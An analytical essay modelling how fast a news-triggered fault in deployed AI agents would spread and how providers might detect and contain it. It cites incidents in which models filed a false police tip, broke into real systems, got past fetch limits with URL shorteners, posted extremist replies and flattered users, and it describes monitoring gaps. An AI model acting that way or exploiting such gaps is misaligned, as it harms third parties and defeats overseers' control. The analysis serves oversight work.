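
If a model reacted badly to news of some event, the agents that read the most news would react first, and their owners would complain. The model's provider would then find the cause and fix it, or withdraw the model, before most other agents had encountered the news. Christiano worried that people might never get a medium-sized warning before a catastrophe, but a few thousand early failures could be such a warning.

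Uneven exposure gives people time to respond only if the early agents misbehave visibly, somebody recognises scattered incidents as one problem, and a remedy reaches the other agents before they encounter the news. The early agents also have to resemble the later ones. In the example, always-on agents account for 97% of the exposures. If a fault appeared only in coding agents, which have different tools and instructions, people would not detect it by watching the always-on agents.

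### How long is the detection window?

The detection window is the time between the first activation that someone notices and the point at which a stated share of agents has been exposed. Assume for now that every exposure makes an agent misbehave, and that people notice one activation in 1,000. The million agents have 186,300 exposures a day between them, so the average wait for the first alert is

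1,000 / 186,300 ≈ 0.0054 days,

or about 8 minutes. If people notice only one activation in 100,000, the wait is about 13 hours.

| Share of agents exposed | Time to reach it | Window if people notice 1 in 1,000 | Window if people notice 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7 hours | 8.5 hours | None (the alert comes 4 hours too late) |
| 10% | 33 hours | 33 hours | 20 hours |
| 25% | 32 days | 32 days | 31 days |

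If people notice one activation in 1,000, the first alert comes after an average of 1,000 exposures, however fast the news spreads. That speed matters more after the alert, while people are working out what to do.

Suppose a remedy takes effect six hours after the first alert. If people notice one activation in 1,000, the alert would come after 8 minutes, and 3.8% of agents would have encountered the news before the remedy takes effect. If people notice only one in 10,000, the alert would come after 77 minutes, and the share would rise to 4.4%. This tenfold drop in detection makes little difference, but taking 60 days to respond would raise the share to 33%. The 60-day figure is probably too high, because it assumes that the event stays equally prominent in what agents read for two months.

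Scheduled tasks could shorten the time to detect and respond by exposing many agents at once. If every always-on agent ran a task just after the news broke, 45,000 agents would be exposed together. That is 4.5% of the population, more than the smooth curve gives after six hours, and no response could be fast enough to prevent it.

These percentages measure exposure, not harm. After six hours, about 38,000 agents would have encountered the news, but most or all of them might keep working as usual. If only one exposure in 100 led to an activation, far fewer agents would misbehave, but the first alert would take 13 hours instead of 8 minutes, assuming people still noticed one activation in 1,000.

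### Would anyone see the first activations?

People can notice an activation only if the agent does something visibly wrong. They would quickly notice an abusive email to a customer, but might miss a wrong figure in a long report. A major event also gives agents good reasons to behave differently. They might cancel trips, sell shares or rewrite delivery notices, and people could easily mistake a bad decision for a sensible response to the crisis.

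No record exists of how often people notice when agents misbehave after reading the news. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. It describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, or got around limits on what it could fetch. Many of these cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, and news had no apparent part in them, but they are still evidence of how long misbehaviour can go unnoticed.

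On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude wrote that the sender had seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page, though the page described no suspect. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in or entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

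Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip because it had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that they found it in the website's records after Anthropic called. The spam filter prevented any harm to the investigation, but it also hid the AI model's misbehaviour. Other organisations' filters could also hide the first activations.

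More serious incidents went undetected for longer. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude models broke into real systems because a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic dates the earliest incident in its first disclosure to April, and it began reviewing its records on 23 July. None of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune (2026). In one incident, a harmful software package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it, including a security company's malware scanner.

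Once Anthropic looked, it found these three incidents quickly, identifying all of them by the day after it stopped the tests (Virtualization Review, 2026). It did not find a fourth, an intrusion from January, until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some runs that had internet access. The company came across those runs while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

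Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A provider can evidently search this many records when it knows what to look for, so most of the delay in these cases came before anyone started looking.

Agents in ordinary use might be easier to watch than the models in the cybersecurity tests, which ran without the safeguards and monitoring that Anthropic normally applies to released models. They might instead be harder to watch, because Anthropic can read its own test transcripts freely but privacy rules limit what its staff can see of customers' work.

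### Connecting separate incidents

Even if several people noticed an activation, each might see only one agent behaving oddly. Suppose a provider acts only after 20 separate reports. The twentieth report would arrive after 2.6 hours on average if people report one activation in 1,000, and after 26 hours if they report one in 10,000. By 26 hours, more than 9% of agents would have been exposed.

Cases of faulty chatbots give some evidence of how long companies take to recognise a pattern and correct it. The last column shows the result of applying each delay to the million agents.

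| Incident | First signs | Time until stopped or reversed | Agents exposed after the same delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's extremist posts, July 2025 | The next morning | 16 hours | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Within 3 days of release | About 5 days | 13% |
| A fault in Claude Sonnet 4, August 2025 | User complaints in early August | 30 days | 24% |
| The false police tip, July 2026 | 72 days | At least 72 days | 35% |

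Grok's fault may be the closest of these to an activation, because what Grok wrote depended on what it read. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI changed the software behind Grok's account on X at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. The change mistakenly restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok then answered extremist posts with extremist replies, some of which praised Hitler.

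xAI noticed the next morning and had disabled the replies within 16 hours of the change. The posts were public, and the company credited "the millions of users on X" for helping it identify the problem quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). An agent that sorts one company's invoices has no such audience.

OpenAI had an early warning about a GPT-4o update and didn't act on it. The update made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before the release, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company released it over 24 and 25 April. By Sunday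 the 27th it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

An alert therefore does little good until someone with the authority to act takes it seriously. One strange report about an agent would probably be taken even less seriously than the testers' doubts were, especially if the provider's measurements looked normal.

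Claude's faults in 2025 were harder to recognise because they were scattered. They had three separate causes, and different users saw different symptoms. Some requests went to the wrong servers, while some answers contained odd characters or broken code. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that users began to complain in early August, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) explains that the complaints at first looked like normal variation. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* says the problems went unnoticed inside the company for too long.

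The longest of these faults lasted from 5 August to 4 September and affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to the status report that Willison (2025) quotes. On 12 September, Anthropic announced that it had identified the causes and taken steps to address each (*Model output quality*, 2025).

A bad reaction to news could look much like this. Only a small share of sessions would be affected, and the same underlying reaction might produce a false invoice in one and a deleted file in another. Unlike with Grok and GPT-4o, engineers wouldn't have a recent update to blame. Their one useful clue would be that the odd behaviour began after the event and only in sessions that contained news of it. A provider could compare those sessions with the rest, but only if someone first suspected a connection.

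### What could the early agents do?

If the early agents can do little harm, a slow response matters less. Anthropic also used its sample of about a million API tool calls to estimate how closely people supervise agents. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

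These figures are encouraging, but one call in five had no apparent safeguard and more than a quarter had no apparent human involvement. The true share with human involvement is probably below 73%, because in manual checks Claude sometimes found involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it found none. The 80% figure for safeguards could be too low, because customers may have safeguards that Anthropic can't see, such as a person who reviews an agent's work before it goes out.

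Suppose the 38,000 agents exposed in the first six hours all reacted, and each made ten more tool calls. At the ordinary rate of 0.8%, about 3,000 of those calls would be irreversible. The real number could be far higher, because that rate reflects what agents normally do, not what their permissions allow. An agent that may email customers might normally do so once in a hundred calls, but an activation could lead it to send an email on every call.

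Reversible actions can still cause lasting harm if nobody reverses them in time. A programmer can restore a deleted file from a backup, but only after noticing that it is missing and before the backup expires.

Supervision is also weaker on complex tasks. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of tool calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

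Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. That might help them notice an activation, but probably only after the agent has acted.

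### Stopping the remaining agents

The provider's quickest options may be to turn off search or change the standing instructions. Turning off search would protect many chat assistants, but not an agent that reads about the event in an email. Users would also dislike losing access to current information on the day they most wanted it. And agents can sometimes get around restrictions. Search Engine Journal reported that several Claude models used URL-shortening services to get past length limits on a tool for fetching pages. A coding agent without its search tool might still download a page with a command.

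OpenAI's overnight change to GPT-4o's instructions reduced the harm before the full reversal began. But here, an instruction that mentioned the event would expose every new session to the news, so the provider would have to use more general wording, such as telling every agent to ask for approval before sending messages or moving money.

Withdrawing the model is more reliable if the provider has something to replace it with. OpenAI could return to the previous GPT-4o because the fault had come with an update. If a model had contained a fault since its release, an older model might contain it too, and the provider would have little time to check. Switching to another company's model may not help either, because different companies' models often make the same mistakes. Without a good replacement, the provider would have to shut down agents that businesses depended on, perhaps because of a few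 unexplained reports. Managers could easily spend the six hours deciding whether the evidence justified a shutdown.

Blocking harmful actions would avoid some of this, because the provider wouldn't need to know that news was the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated monitor for test environments that can block a dangerous action before it happens, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic has also added measures that it uses in most evaluations and for most of its own agents running its frontier models. In the company's tests, these measures stopped every case from the October report. That is a good sign, but the company already knew what those cases looked like, and an activation might involve quite different actions. The October report announced no changes to web access in Anthropic's customer products.

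A provider can also warn other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed intrusions by their models in July 2026, and Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). OpenAI's disclosure may have led Anthropic to look for a problem that had gone undetected since spring. After an activation, a warning would be most useful if different companies' models shared the fault, or if customers ran the faulty model in products that the provider couldn't monitor well.

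Warnings can be slow. Anthropic messaged the Philadelphia police nine days after it discovered the false tip. US officials have since said that notifying others about security incidents and correcting them is "not optional" for AI companies, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). A rule like that could shorten the delay after a company discovers an incident, but it wouldn't speed up the discovery.

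### Models that nobody can withdraw

All of these remedies work best when the model runs on its provider's computers. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can publish a warning and a corrected version, but each owner has to see the warning, stop the agent and install the new files. Some owners won't, and the developer may not know who they are. Marketing AI Institute quotes the commentator Roetzer as saying "you can't roll these things back" about open models, after OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o.

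Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can withdraw them. Suppose all the agents in the example ran on one open-weight model, nine-tenths of them through hosts and the rest on their owners' machines. If the hosts withdrew the model after six hours and no individual owner acted, the share of agents exposed would rise from 3.8% to 6.7% after 60 days. That is much lower than 33%, but nearly 100,000 agents would still be running the faulty model.

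Locally run agents may still depend on outside services. A commercial search company can cut off an agent's access, and a bank or email provider can block its account. But these firms would have to know which accounts belonged to agents running the faulty model, which is difficult when only the owner has a record of it.

### The most exposed agents may matter most

The 3.8% figure weights every agent equally, so it could greatly understate the danger. Always-on agents read the most news and need the least prompting to act. After six hours, 36% of them would have encountered the event, compared with 0.5% of chat assistants. If always-on agents also controlled money, mailboxes or important computer systems, most of the possible damage might come from agents that encountered the news before anyone could respond.

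Suppose each always-on agent could do ten times as much damage as any other agent. Weighted by potential damage, 19% of the population would be exposed after six hours, rather than 3.8%, and 44% after a day. A slow response would then protect mostly agents that could do comparatively little harm.

Anthropic's API data partly support this worry. Claude scored groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy (how independently the agent seemed to be working) and for the harm that could follow if something went wrong.

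| Group of tool calls | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks on whether computer systems are working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Cryptocurrency trading for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Monitoring email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Installing fixes on live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |

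The first four groups resemble always-on agents and have low risk scores, while the riskier work in the last two rows was less autonomous. This pattern is desirable, but the scores are averages, so the same group could include a trading agent with a small account and one with a company's reserves. Anthropic also leaves out groups with too few customers or tool calls, so an unusual agent with dangerous permissions might not appear. The company found few groups with both high autonomy and high risk, and thought many of the riskiest were security tests. It expects agents at these extremes to become more common.

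The scores also reflect what the agents were doing at the time. An email monitor that only alerts staff scores low, even if its owner has given it permission to reply to and delete messages.

Highly exposed agents are also the easiest to list and watch, which is a good reply to the worry about them. If a scheduled agent runs on a company's servers, the company has a record of when it runs and which accounts it can use. OpenAI could presumably find every scheduled task in ChatGPT within minutes, but it would have no such list of the chats in which someone was about to ask about the news. In the example, a provider that monitored always-on agents closely would be watching a tenth of the population but almost all of the early exposures. That should make it much more likely to notice the first activations.

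Providers could also pause these agents as a precaution. Stopping every always-on agent one hour after the news appeared would reduce the share of the population exposed after a day from 9.0% to 1.3%. Users could probably do without most meeting reminders and inbox summaries for an afternoon, so pausing these agents would be an easier decision than shutting down a whole model. A pause could still cause harm if an agent handled emergencies or open trades, and the owners of such agents would need a person ready to take over.

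Owners can prepare without knowing which event might cause trouble. A company could let its inbox monitor read everything but require a person to approve outgoing messages. Dots and Muse already have similar limits on some actions. The agent would still encounter the news just as early, but it could do less before anyone noticed.

Agents that people run for themselves are harder to list. No central register records who has installed OpenClaw or which accounts each agent can use. If an OpenClaw agent runs on a commercial model, the provider may be able to detect it from its regular wake-ups. Anthropic's analysis identified a group of calls made during such wake-ups. But the company can't reliably link separate requests into sessions, so it might know that thousands of these agents were running without being able to tell which ones could send money. If the same agent ran on downloaded weights,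 its owner might be the only person who knew it existed.
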